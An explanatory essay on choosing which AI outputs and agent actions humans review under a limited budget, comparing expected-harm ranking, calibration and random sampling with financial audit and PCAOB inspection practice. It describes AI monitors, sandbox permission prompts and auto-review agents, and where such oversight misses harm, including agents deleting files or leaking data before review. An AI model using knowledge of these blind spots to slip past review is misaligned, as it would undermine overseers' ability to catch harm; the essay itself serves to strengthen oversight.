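# Ranking AI outputs by estimated harm for limited human review: lessons from audit and inspection

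## The problem of choosing which AI outputs a person should check

Organizations that run AI systems at scale cannot have a person read everything those systems produce. Developers therefore give each output a risk score, a number estimating how likely the output is to be a problem, how bad the problem would be, or both, and send the highest-scoring outputs to human reviewers. An output can be an answer to a user, one model's judgment of another's work, or a single action by an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files. Financial auditors, tax authorities and safety inspectors have long had to choose a few accounts, returns or workplaces to check out of many, and researchers have studied how well they choose.

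In AI review, the shortage of reviewers' time has grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but they are close to the right measure of reviewers' workload, because somebody has to read them. The company expects that if people cannot keep pace, human review "will become the bottleneck to AI development".

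Human review also shows signs of strain outside the companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) counted reviewers' comments in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level where the code showed traces of AI use, and to 46% where it showed none. Comment counts are a rough measure of how carefully people review, since a careful reviewer with nothing to add leaves no comment.

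A review budget is the number of items, or hours of work, that reviewers can handle in a period. Reviewers usually use a risk-ranked queue: they sort the items by risk score and review from the top until the budget runs out. With a decent score, they catch far more errors than they would by choosing items at random. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) applied learned risk scores to 26,710 judgments by AI evaluators and found that reviewing the top tenth would catch about 59% of one type of error and 37% of another, compared with an average of 10% of each for a tenth chosen at random. About four in ten errors of the first type, and more than six in ten of the second, would still go unreviewed.

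### Blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A person can check an agent's action before it takes effect or afterwards. Checking beforehand lets the person block the action, which can prevent all of the harm, but the agent has to wait, so these checks need to be quick and few. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI keeps them few in Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and asks for permission to act outside it. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission. Manual approval would have interrupted a user 720 times. Instead, a second AI agent approved 713 of the requests and denied 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of the 7 denied cases, so a person was asked about only 3.

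People are bad at reviewing large numbers of permission prompts. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been careless because they had no code of their own at stake, but the decline within a session is explained by fatigue, not by that carelessness.

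A reviewer who checks outputs after the fact doesn't have to hurry and can read the whole transcript, which is the record of an agent's instructions, words and actions during a task. IT Brief Australia describes a system at OpenAI in which a monitor, an AI model that reads another model's transcripts and flags suspicious ones, went through tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to people on the safety and security teams. By the time a person reads a transcript, however, the agent may already have deleted files or leaked data, and the reviewer can only limit the damage, repair it or prevent a repeat. The same output can therefore belong near the top of a queue for blocking and much lower in a queue for later review.

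### Ranking by expected harm

Sorting outputs by probability of harm alone would put a likely typo above an unlikely leak of customer data. The standard solution is to sort by expected harm, p × h, where p is the probability that an output is harmful and h is the size of the harm if it is. An output with a 5% chance of doing 100 units of harm has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5. The unit can be money, hours of repair work or anything else that adds up. Severity grades are harder to use because the scale doesn't define how many harms of one grade equal one harm of a higher grade. When Anthropic graded agent sessions from 0 to 10, for example, a 7 stood for damage such as deleting rows from a production database and a 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company.

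With a budget of B reviews, reviewers cover the most expected harm by checking the B items with the highest p × h. If they leave out an item with a higher p × h than one they check, exchanging the two raises the total. In *A new perspective on classification*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) proved a more general version that applies when the number of available reviewers is uncertain. In their example, a bank can send only a few card transactions to its fraud investigators and does not know how many investigators will be free. Let w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … be the probabilities that a first, second and further investigator is available, and r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ … the predicted payoffs of the cases. The bank does best by assigning the case with the highest predicted payoff to the first investigator, the next highest to the second, and so on, because swapping cases i and j (with i < j) would reduce the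 expected payoff by (wᵢ − wⱼ)(rᵢ − rⱼ), which is never negative.

That proof takes the payoffs as given, but they are predictions. Sorting AI outputs by p × h is therefore the best use of a fixed review budget only if the estimates of p and h are right, each review costs the same, and a review prevents the harm.

Differences in reading time are the easiest of these to deal with. Reviewers with limited time can rank transcripts by expected harm divided by reading time. A transcript with an expected harm of 6 that takes three hours to read scores 2 per hour. One with an expected harm of 1 that takes twenty minutes scores 3 per hour, so it should come first.

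Review doesn't prevent all harm, because reviewers miss things and sometimes act too late. This reduces the total harm prevented, but it doesn't change the ranking if review prevents the same share of harm for every item. If that share varies, the ranking can change. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) therefore proposes basing priority on wrongness, impact, the scope for intervention and the resources a review requires.

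That leaves the estimates themselves, and here the trouble is harder to see from inside the queue.

### An example with 90 reviews

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs in a period and the reviewers can check 90 of them. The outputs fall into three groups.

| Group | Outputs | Estimated p | Harm h | Expected harm per output | Expected harm of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
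| B | 90 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 450 |
| C | 900 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 900 |

Sorting by probability selects all 10 outputs in group A and 80 in group B, which covers 20 + 400 = 420 units of expected harm. Sorting by expected harm selects the 90 outputs in group B and covers 450. Either method leaves roughly two thirds of the 1,370 total units unreviewed, mostly in group C, where no single output seems worth the time. Reviewers will also miss some problems in the outputs they check. If they caught 13.6% of problems, as Anthropic's testers did, reviewing group B would prevent about 61 of its 450 units.

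If the true probability in group C is 0.01, ten times the estimate, each output in that group has an expected harm of 10. The expected harm is then 9,000 for the group and 9,470 for all the outputs together. The 90 reviews still go to group B and still cover 450, while 90 reviews in group C would cover 900. Reviewing 90 outputs chosen at random from all 1,000 would cover about 852 on average, nearly twice as much as the ranked queue.

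An error smaller than a factor of ten would also make the ranking wrong, because group C should rank above group B once C's true probability exceeds 0.005. Errors of that size are easy to make with rare events, since there are few past cases to estimate from, and a large h multiplies any error. The review results don't reveal the mistake either. Reviewers read 90 outputs from group B and find four or five problems, as the scores predicted, so they have no reason to doubt the scores.

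### Good rankings with bad probabilities

Calibration fails in group C. Calibration is the agreement between estimated and observed frequencies, so about 10% of items scored at 10% should turn out to be problems. It is separate from putting items in the right order, which is commonly measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect order.

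The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). *ProbGuard* (2026), which presents a method for estimating safety risk, computes it by sorting predictions into ten equally wide bins and comparing the average predicted risk in each bin with the average target value. The ECE is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of items in each bin. A lower ECE means better calibration.

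A detector can rank outputs well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask Jev*, tested Jev, a model trained specifically to return calibrated probabilities, on 44 benchmarks of AI failures such as deception and jailbreaks. With one generic question per benchmark, its median AUROC was 0.886, which is good for a detector that had seen no labelled examples. Its median expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.168, against a null value of 0.074, because its average probability differed from the actual share of failures in each benchmark. Guard models, which screen prompts and responses for safety, have a similar weakness. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured an ECE of 0.1384 for the guard model Qwen3Guard and 0.0875 for their own.

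Poor calibration may do no damage to a queue sorted by probability alone, because only the order counts. When each probability is multiplied by h, its size matters too. In the example, a detector that scores group C at 0.001 and one that scores it at 0.01 put the three groups in the same order of probability, so their AUROC is identical. ECE hardly helps either, because it averages over all items and can stay low even when a very small probability is off by a factor of ten. If group C's true probability is 0.01, the first detector's ECE is only about 0.008, far better than any of the published figures above, but its expected-harm queue is still in reverse order.

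Guo and colleagues recommend using ten labelled items to help set Jev's alarm threshold. This is sensible for common failures, but ten labels are too few to distinguish a failure rate of 0.001 from one of 0.01.

Some training methods may make estimates for low-ranked cases less accurate. Vanderschueren and colleagues got higher expected profit by training a model directly to rank the cases most likely to fit within capacity, instead of also training it to estimate accurate probabilities for cases that nobody would take up. That trade is reasonable when the low-ranked cases really are worthless, but in the example it would put less emphasis on group C during training.

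### What chance selection adds

To check whether risk scores are keeping harmful items out of the queue, reviewers can choose a share of the items they review at random, regardless of score. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends full human review of a random fraction of cases because an AI system tends to repeat the same error across many cases, and the error goes unexamined in the cases that nobody selects. Random reviews also provide new training data, which eases the problem of selective labels, where the true outcome is known only for items that somebody chose to review.

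In the 90-review example, nine reviews could be moved from the queue to outputs drawn at random from the 919 that the queue would then leave out. If the scores are right, this modestly reduces the expected harm covered, from 450 to about 414. If group C's true probability is 0.01, the expected harm covered rises to about 494. The main benefit, though, is information, and the amount nine reviews provide is simple to calculate.

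Suppose a fraction f of all items are problems, and reviewers check n items drawn at random. Each item they check is harmless with probability 1 − f, and all n are harmless with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability of finding at least one problem is therefore 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to calculate how many comprehension audits are needed, a new kind of inspection they proposed in October 2026. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors pick a piece of AI research work, such as an experiment or a change to a training recipe, and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 random audits in a quarter have a 99% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. The same chance requires 44 audits at a failure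 rate of 10%, and 90 at 5%.

Those numbers hold only if selection is random and failures occur independently. The second assumption is doubtful in a company where one overstretched team may be behind many of the contributions, because auditors would learn much the same thing from each audit of that team. The formula also assumes that auditors recognize every failure they encounter. If they recognize only half, the 99% drops to about 90%. Detecting a failure also reveals little about how common failures are, since a single failure in 17 audits is compatible with a failure rate below 1% and with one of 28%. No lab has tried the scheme yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time, which suggests how tight this kind of review budget is.

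Rare problems need far larger samples. If each output in group C has a 0.01 probability of being a problem, reviewers need to check 299 at random to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. At nine random reviews per period, that takes about 34 periods, which is tolerable if a period is a day but much too slow if it is a quarter.

Random checks that find nothing also give some information about the true rate. If that rate is f, the probability that n checks all find nothing is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, credits this rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends looking at the upper limit before calling a technique safe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* restricts the rule to samples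 of more than 30 and also asks how thorough the methods for detecting the event were, a question that applies equally to AI review. In the example, 90 random checks in group C that find nothing would put its rate at no more than about 3.3%, but the queue is already wrong if the rate is 0.5%. Ruling out a rate of 0.5% takes 600 checks that find nothing.

Random selection can give some items a higher chance of review than others, as long as reviewers know each item's inclusion probability, the chance that it is selected. They can then estimate prevalence, the share of all items that are problems, by weighting each problem they find by 1 / inclusion probability. Suppose reviewers with a larger budget check all 100 outputs in groups A and B, and a random 90 of the 900 in group C. They find 6 problems in groups A and B and 1 in group C. Each of the 6 has a weight of 1 because its inclusion probability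 was 1. The problem in group C had an inclusion probability of 90/900 = 0.1, so it has a weight of 10 and represents itself and nine unchecked problems. The estimate is 16 problems in 1,000 outputs, or 1.6%. Without weighting, it would be 7 out of 190, or 3.7%. The weighted estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one period, since one more problem found in group C would have raised it to 2.6%.

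A count from the top of a ranked queue can't be corrected this way, because everything below the cut-off has an inclusion probability of zero and no weight can make up for that. In the 90-review example, reviewers find 4.5 problems on average, a rate of 5%, whether the score for group C is right or ten times too low. The true overall rate is 0.74% in the first case and 1.55% in the second. A better score or more reviewers would also raise the count, even if the AI system's behaviour stayed the same. OpenAI's roughly 1,000 alerts have the same limitation. Dividing them by tens of millions of sessions gives only a rate of alerts, and many of those alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests.

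Risk scores can guide sampling without biasing the estimated rate of violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given rule. A post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views multiplied by the sum of its risk score and a small constant. The constant keeps every post selectable, however low its risk score. The system divides each finding by its selection probability, so an outdated risk score mostly widens the margin of error and leaves the estimate unbiased.

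Weighting cannot correct wrong labels, and when a problem is rare, false alarms are the most damaging labelling errors. If 0.1% of posts break a rule and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the posts that don't, about half of the recorded violations are false, and the measured rate is nearly double the real one. Dobi and colleagues use a language model to label posts, check its labels against human judgments, and treat sudden rises in the measured rate as suspect until people have reviewed the posts that caused them.

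Comprehension audits would combine random selection and risk cues less formally. Auditors could choose a piece of work because it is important or novel, because automated metrics suggest that no person reviewed it, or at random. Bodkin and colleagues expect risk cues to matter most at low failure rates, where random audits alone would be too slow. The 99% figure does not apply to audits that start from a suspicion, and their failure rate describes only suspicious work. Under the proposal, auditors would therefore report the results of the two kinds of selection separately. After a first look, they could drop a case if the people involved seem to understand the work or the risk is low, unless the case was selected at random. Removing the reassuring cases from a random sample would overstate the failure rate.

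## Financial audits: choosing transactions to test and audits to inspect

An auditor tests only a small part of the transactions behind a company's financial statements, then gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the firms that audit listed companies, then inspects a small part of the auditors' work. Auditors and inspectors both choose some of what they examine by judging risk and some at random. Auditors must follow strict rules about what they may conclude from each kind of selection, but people who read the inspection results have no such rules to follow.

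### Deciding how much to test

Auditors plan their work with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that neither the company nor the auditor catches a material misstatement, an error big enough to influence a reasonable reader. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error arises in an account, control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor decides how much audit risk is acceptable, estimates inherent and control risk, and from these works out how thorough the tests have to be.

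The PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, *AS 2315*, gives an example in which an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5%, sets inherent risk at 100%, and thinks the company's controls would stop half of all material errors. Detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 / (1 × 0.5) = 10%. The auditor also uses analytical procedures, such as comparing a sales total with the number of units shipped. If those procedures would miss 30% of material errors, the item-by-item tests can miss 0.10 / 0.30 = 33%. An auditor who relied on neither the controls nor the analytical procedures could let the item-by-item tests miss only 5%. For a $5 million account in which the auditor can tolerate an error of $250,000, the sampling method described below would require about 22 selections at 33% and 60 at 5%.

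The auditor avoids those 38 selections by relying on two estimates. If the controls and the analytical procedures would actually catch nothing, the chance of missing a material error is 33%, not the 5% the auditor believes. Both estimates can easily be wrong at once, because managers who override the controls may also doctor the figures that the auditor uses for comparison, yet the model multiplies the risks as if they were independent. The PCAOB presents the model as an aid that some auditors find useful, not as a complete formula.

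Underestimating risk does the most harm when an account looks safe. If the auditor puts control risk at 10% and expects analytical procedures to miss 30% of errors, the product is 3%. This is below the acceptable 5%, so the auditor may skip the item-by-item test. The outputs in group C went unread in the 90-review example for the same reason.

### Items picked for risk and items drawn by chance

Under AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, auditors can test every item, pick specific items (such as invoices above a certain amount or entries that look suspicious), draw a sample, or combine these methods. AS 2315 requires them to examine individually any item for which they can't accept the risk that a sample would miss it, such as one that could by itself contain an error as large as the tolerable misstatement. The tolerable misstatement is the largest error the auditor can accept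 in the account. Auditors then sample from the remaining items that need testing.

Auditors are not allowed to apply the error rate among hand-picked items to the rest of the account. Suppose an auditor picks the 20 most suspicious invoices out of 1,000 and finds that 5 are wrong. Applying that 25% rate to all 1,000 would give 250 wrong invoices, which is probably far too many. But the true number may not be small, because the other 980 invoices had no chance of selection and may contain errors that don't look suspicious.

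A sample can support a projection because every item in the pool had a chance of selection. ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, requires this, and national regulators publish their own editions, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022). In statistical sampling, the auditor must also know each item's chance of selection and can therefore weight findings by that probability. In the PCAOB's simplest example, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000, finds overstatements totaling $3,000 among the 50 items tested, and projects $3,000 × 20 = $60,000 to the population. The auditor then adds the actual amount of any errors in items examined in full and compares the total with the tolerable misstatement.

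A projection is valid only for the group that the sample came from. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) gives the example of an account where 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. A sample of those large items supports a conclusion about only that 90%. The auditor needs other evidence for the remaining 10%, unless it is too small to matter.

Some less prominent rules in ISA 530 would suit AI review well. If an auditor can't test a selected item, for example because the paperwork is lost and there is no other way to check, the item counts as an error. Auditors are expected to treat an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", and they must first do extra work to become highly certain that it isn't representative. When several errors share a feature, such as a location or a period, the auditor may go on to examine every item that has it. Reviewers of AI transcripts will be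 tempted to skip a file that won't open, or to dismiss a strange failure as a fluke. Both are harder to justify in AI review than in auditing, because the same model runs in every session and can repeat the failure in any of them.

AS 2315 also requires auditors to revise a risk assessment when a sample contains more errors than the assessment implied, and to reconsider other tests they based on it. Reviewers have little opportunity to make this kind of correction if they work from a risk-ranked queue that includes no randomly selected items.

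When auditors test whether a company follows its own procedures, such as approving payments, they often care about the rate of failures rather than an amount of money. If the tolerable rate is 5%, the PCAOB regards 60 sampled items without a failure as adequate evidence. This agrees with the 3/n rule, since 3/60 is 5%. Two failures in 60 would be too many, even though the observed rate is only 3.3%, because a sample of 60 would contain two or fewer failures about 42% of the time if the true rate were exactly 5%.

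### Sampling by the dollar

Ordinary margins of error are unreliable for estimating the total error in a ledger, because nearly all the items are correct. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a survey of the field from the National Academies Press, reproduces a simulation by Frost and Tamura that used samples of 100 items from ledgers where 1% of items were overstated. The true total error exceeded the calculated upper limit 48.5% of the time, though this was supposed to happen only 2.5% of the time. More than a third of such samples contain no errors, and the calculated margin of error is then zero.

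Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells and Frederick Stephan of Princeton University developed a way round this, which Stringer presented to statisticians in 1963. It became monetary-unit sampling, in which the auditor samples individual dollars instead of invoices or customer accounts.

Suppose a company's ledger shows that customers owe it $5 million. The auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $250,000, wants 95% confidence, and expects to find no errors. The auditor first decides how many dollars to select. A sample that would contain three errors on average has about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of containing none. The auditor therefore needs a sample that would include three false dollars on average if $250,000 of the ledger were false. This means selecting one dollar in every $250,000 / 3 = $83,333, or $5,000,000 / $83,333 = 60 dollars in total.

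Next, the auditor lists the items with a running total, chooses a random starting point within the first $83,333, and selects the dollar there and every 83,333rd dollar after it. A single dollar can't be right or wrong, so the auditor examines the whole item that contains it. An item of $8,333 has a 10% chance of selection, and an item of $41,667 has a 50% chance. Any item of $83,333 or more is certain to be selected, because the selected dollars are $83,333 apart. If every examined item is correct, the upper limit on the total overstatement is 3 × $83,333 = $250,000, and the auditor can accept the account.

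Now suppose one of the selected items, recorded at $40,000, should have been $20,000. Auditors call the overstated fraction the taint, which is 50% here. The item represents a whole interval of $83,333, so the projected error is 0.5 × $83,333, or about $41,700. The upper limit rises by more than that, because finding one error makes it more plausible that the sample missed others. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the average number of errors goes from 3.00 when the auditor finds none to 4.75 when the auditor finds one, an increase of 1.75. HighBond's *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit sample*, a manual for audit software, gives the calculation for each error as taint × interval × this kind of increment, added to the basic allowance:

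$250,000 + (0.5 × $83,333 × 1.75) = about $322,900

The account fails, although the best estimate of the error is only a sixth of the tolerable amount. The auditor planned for no errors and so chose the smallest possible sample, with which even one half-wrong item makes the account fail. Accepting the account despite one such error would have required an interval of about $64,500, or 78 selections. The auditor can now extend the sample or ask the company's managers to look for further errors and correct them. If the half-wrong item had been recorded at $100,000, the auditor would add the actual $50,000 without projecting it, because the sample already includes every item of that size.

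Simulations in the National Academies survey suggest that Stringer's upper limit achieves at least the stated confidence level, but often overstates the possible error by a wide margin. An auditor may then do costly extra work on an account that is fine. The survey also reports that nobody had satisfactorily explained why the formula works, although the method is widely used.

The method often misses understatements. A debt recorded at $1,000 that should be $100,000 has only a 1.2% chance of selection, and a debt recorded at zero has none. The calculation above assumes that no item is overstated by more than its recorded amount and that none is understated. This is reasonable for money owed by customers, where most errors are overstatements. It's less suitable for inventory, where errors go both ways, or for unpaid bills, where understatements are more common.

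### When the size of an item is an estimate

Monetary-unit sampling gives larger items a greater chance of selection, but it doesn't require the auditor to estimate how likely each item is to be wrong. The auditor knows each recorded amount before testing, and that amount limits how overstated the item can be. AI outputs have no recorded amount, so reviewers using the method would have to substitute h, an estimate of the harm an output would do if it were harmful.

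In the 90-review example, the values of h total 909,100 units, of which 900,000 are in group C. Selecting in proportion to h would therefore assign 89 of the 90 reviews to group C, regardless of its estimated probability of harm. If the true probability is 0.001, these reviews would cover about 94 units of expected harm, far fewer than the 450 covered by the ranked queue. If it is 0.01, they would cover about 895. The method protects reviewers against a bad estimate of p, but it covers much less expected harm when the estimate is good. It does not protect them against a bad estimate of h, since an output whose harm they underestimate a hundredfold is in the same position as the $1,000 debt.

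The upper limit would also be too loose to be reassuring. After 90 reviews without a problem, reviewers could be 95% confident only that total harm was below 3 × 909,100 / 90, or about 30,300 units, which is more than three times the expected harm in the bad case. Auditors can work with such a limit because an error of 5% in an account is often tolerable, but few companies would accept 5% of the worst harm their AI system could do.

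Both the audit risk model and the sampling formula assume that a person who examines an error recognizes it. In its model, the PCAOB treats the risk of missing the error as negligible because it considers planning and supervision able to reduce the risk to that level. AI developers can't assume this. If reviewers recognized only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance that 60 selections would reveal a 5% error rate would fall from 95% to 34%.

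### Items missing from the ledger

Sampling a ledger can't reveal a transaction that nobody entered, however large the sample. Auditors call this the problem of completeness. An auditor who writes to every customer on the list of debtors may confirm every debt and still learn nothing about customers missing from the list.

Auditors can look for missing entries by starting from another record and working towards the ledger. To find unrecorded sales, they can sample shipping documents and check that each shipment has a matching sale. To find unrecorded bills, they can sample payments the company made after the end of the year and check whether it owed the money before then. AS 2315 recommends both tests. Under ISA 530, auditors are also expected to obtain evidence that the population is complete before they sample from it. AS 1105 requires them to test the completeness of information the company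 supplies, or the controls over it.

The shipping documents help only if the person who left out the sale didn't also destroy them. Records from an independent source, such as the freight company, are better. The equivalent for AI review would be a record of agents' activity that doesn't depend on the transcript store, so that reviewers could discover transcripts missing from a search.

### Do auditors look in the right places?

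Some simple signs of risk predict errors. Johnson, Leitch and Neter studied data from a large accounting firm, in work summarized by the National Academies survey. The median error rate was 2.4% of items in 55 audits of customers' debts and 15.4% in 26 audits of inventory. Items with larger recorded amounts were also more likely to be wrong, which supports giving them a greater chance of selection. On average, though, the errors in larger items were no bigger in dollars. The error rates are probably higher than in a typical audit, because the researchers chose data sets with many errors in order to study how the errors were distributed.

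Durney, Elder and Glover (2014), in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, examined 160 uses of audit sampling at one large firm after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened American audit rules and created the PCAOB. Errors were rarer and smaller than in previous research, and auditors drew larger samples and were better at evaluating the errors they found. Durney and colleagues conclude that earlier criticisms of sampling techniques may not be a serious concern for most applications.

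Auditors' risk ratings influence how much work they do, but auditors can also adjust their risk judgments to fit the amount of work they find acceptable. In *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing*, Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen examined working papers from one of the four largest firms and found that risk assessments affected the nature, timing and extent of auditors' procedures. In *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance*, 149 experienced auditors used an official aid that turns judgments about risk and tolerable error into a sample size. They tended to "work backward", choosing inputs that produced a sample size they found acceptable. An extra worksheet for setting the tolerable error made samples slightly larger but did not end the practice. An AI company that sets alert thresholds with its reviewers' workload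 in mind could make the same mistake without noticing, because the threshold would still look like a judgment about risk.

Old ratings also tend to persist. *Prepopulating Audit Workpapers with Prior Year Assessments* (2018) compared auditors whose forms contained last year's risk ratings with auditors given blank forms. Those with the filled-in forms were less accurate about risks that had changed, because they were more likely to keep the old rating and to work fast. AI systems change more often than most companies' accounts, so a score carried over from an earlier model deserves more suspicion than a rating from last year's audit.

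It is hard to tell from ordinary audit data whether the risk ratings are accurate. Caster, Massey and Wright, in *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors*, point out that most studies of accounting errors use errors that auditors detected, and assume that few went undetected or that the undetected ones were similar. Suppose two accounts both have an error rate of 5%, and the auditor tests 60 items in the account rated risky and 22 in the account rated safe. The auditor will find about three errors in the first and one in the second, which seems to confirm the ratings. Comparing error rates instead of counts corrects for the number of items tested, but the rates can still mislead if auditors examine each item more carefully in accounts rated risky. A fair test would check random items from both accounts equally thoroughly, preferably with checkers who don't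 know the ratings.

### How the PCAOB chooses audits to inspect

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. In 2024 it inspected 171 firms and reviewed parts of more than 800 audits. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that inspectors choose most audits because they see a heightened risk of material misstatement. They consider economic trends, the company's industry and market value, the audit firm and partner, and past inspection results. They choose the rest at random "to provide an element of unpredictability". Audit firms can't influence either selection.

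Risk also guides what inspectors read within each audit. According to the PCAOB's procedures for 2026, they generally concentrate on areas that are complex or important, have a higher risk of misstatement, or have had problems before. So even when an audit is chosen at random, the parts they read are not a random sample of the audit firm's work.

The most widely quoted result is the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, named after the part of the report that lists it. In such an audit, the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, which gives the profession's view, reports that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to the company restating its accounts. That number probably understates the errors, since inspectors see the auditor's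 files and not the company's books. Still, it shows that deficiency rates mainly measure how well auditors check, and only indirectly how much harm audits fail to prevent.

### The fall in deficiency rates

Across all inspected firms, the deficiency rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audit companies worth about 80% of the American stock market, it fell from 26% to 20%. The PCAOB's staff credited the larger firms' gains to more work in person, better training, and closer supervision, among other things. In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections, and the Big Four's rate had dropped to 8%. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the rates for each of the six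 largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved this much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, he calculates that the previous trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%. He estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that the fall from 20% to 8% was due to chance. He suspects the regulators. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four reports for 2024 all had the same date, but those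 for 2025 were dated from May 21 to July 22, with EY's last. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation for the spread is that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed, though he admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

The odds Kramer gives are good evidence against luck in the draw, but they don't help to choose between better audits, softer inspectors and a different selection of audits. His trend line is weaker evidence because it starts in 2022, when the rate was already high. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives Big Four rates of 12% for 2020 and 16% for 2021. Deloitte's rate was 4% in 2020. The 8% rate is the lowest in six years, but it isn't absurdly low compared with these earlier figures.

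The timing is also some evidence that the improvement didn't come only from a late intervention. Before the new chair took office in February 2026, the PCAOB's acting chair had already reported that preliminary findings from the 2025 inspections showed continued improvement at the six largest firms. The smaller two of the six also improved, BDO by 26 percentage points, which fits poorly with special treatment for the Big Four, although the Big Four's rate fell more in proportion. But Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found a slight increase in audits with findings in 2025, so whatever improved American results didn't improve results everywhere.

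When the results came out, EY called its 5% rate a "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, and Deloitte pointed to its use of AI alongside human auditors. Both firms said this before Kramer's article, so they didn't address his point about the dates or the possible removal of findings. The most useful evidence would be the draft reports. Kramer suggests that companies' audit committees, the board members who oversee the auditor, ask to see which findings disappeared between the draft and final versions and why. An AI company could keep the same kind of record for its reviewers' findings, since its managers have at least as strong a motive to tone them down.

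### What a changing selection does to the rate

Kramer also asks whether the PCAOB changed how it selected audits between 2024 and 2025. Such a change could shift the deficiency rate a lot even if the quality of audits and inspections stayed the same. Suppose 30% of complex audits and 5% of simple ones are deficient. If 60% of the inspected audits are complex, the overall rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5% = 20%. If inspectors reduce the complex share to 40%, the rate drops to 15%. To reach 8%, they would have to reduce the complex share to 12%, almost abandoning selection by risk. These numbers are invented but plausible, and they suggest that a moderate change in selection could explain part of the fall, but not all of it.

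The PCAOB changes how it selects audits from year to year. In 2024 it reviewed more audits at annually inspected firms because of heightened risks in certain industries, and it emphasized regional banks, mergers and technology companies with complex revenue. These choices make sense for finding deficient audits, but they make deficiency rates harder to compare from one year to the next. An inspector who gets better at spotting risky audits will raise the deficiency rate, just as a better risk score raises the number of problems found in an AI review queue.

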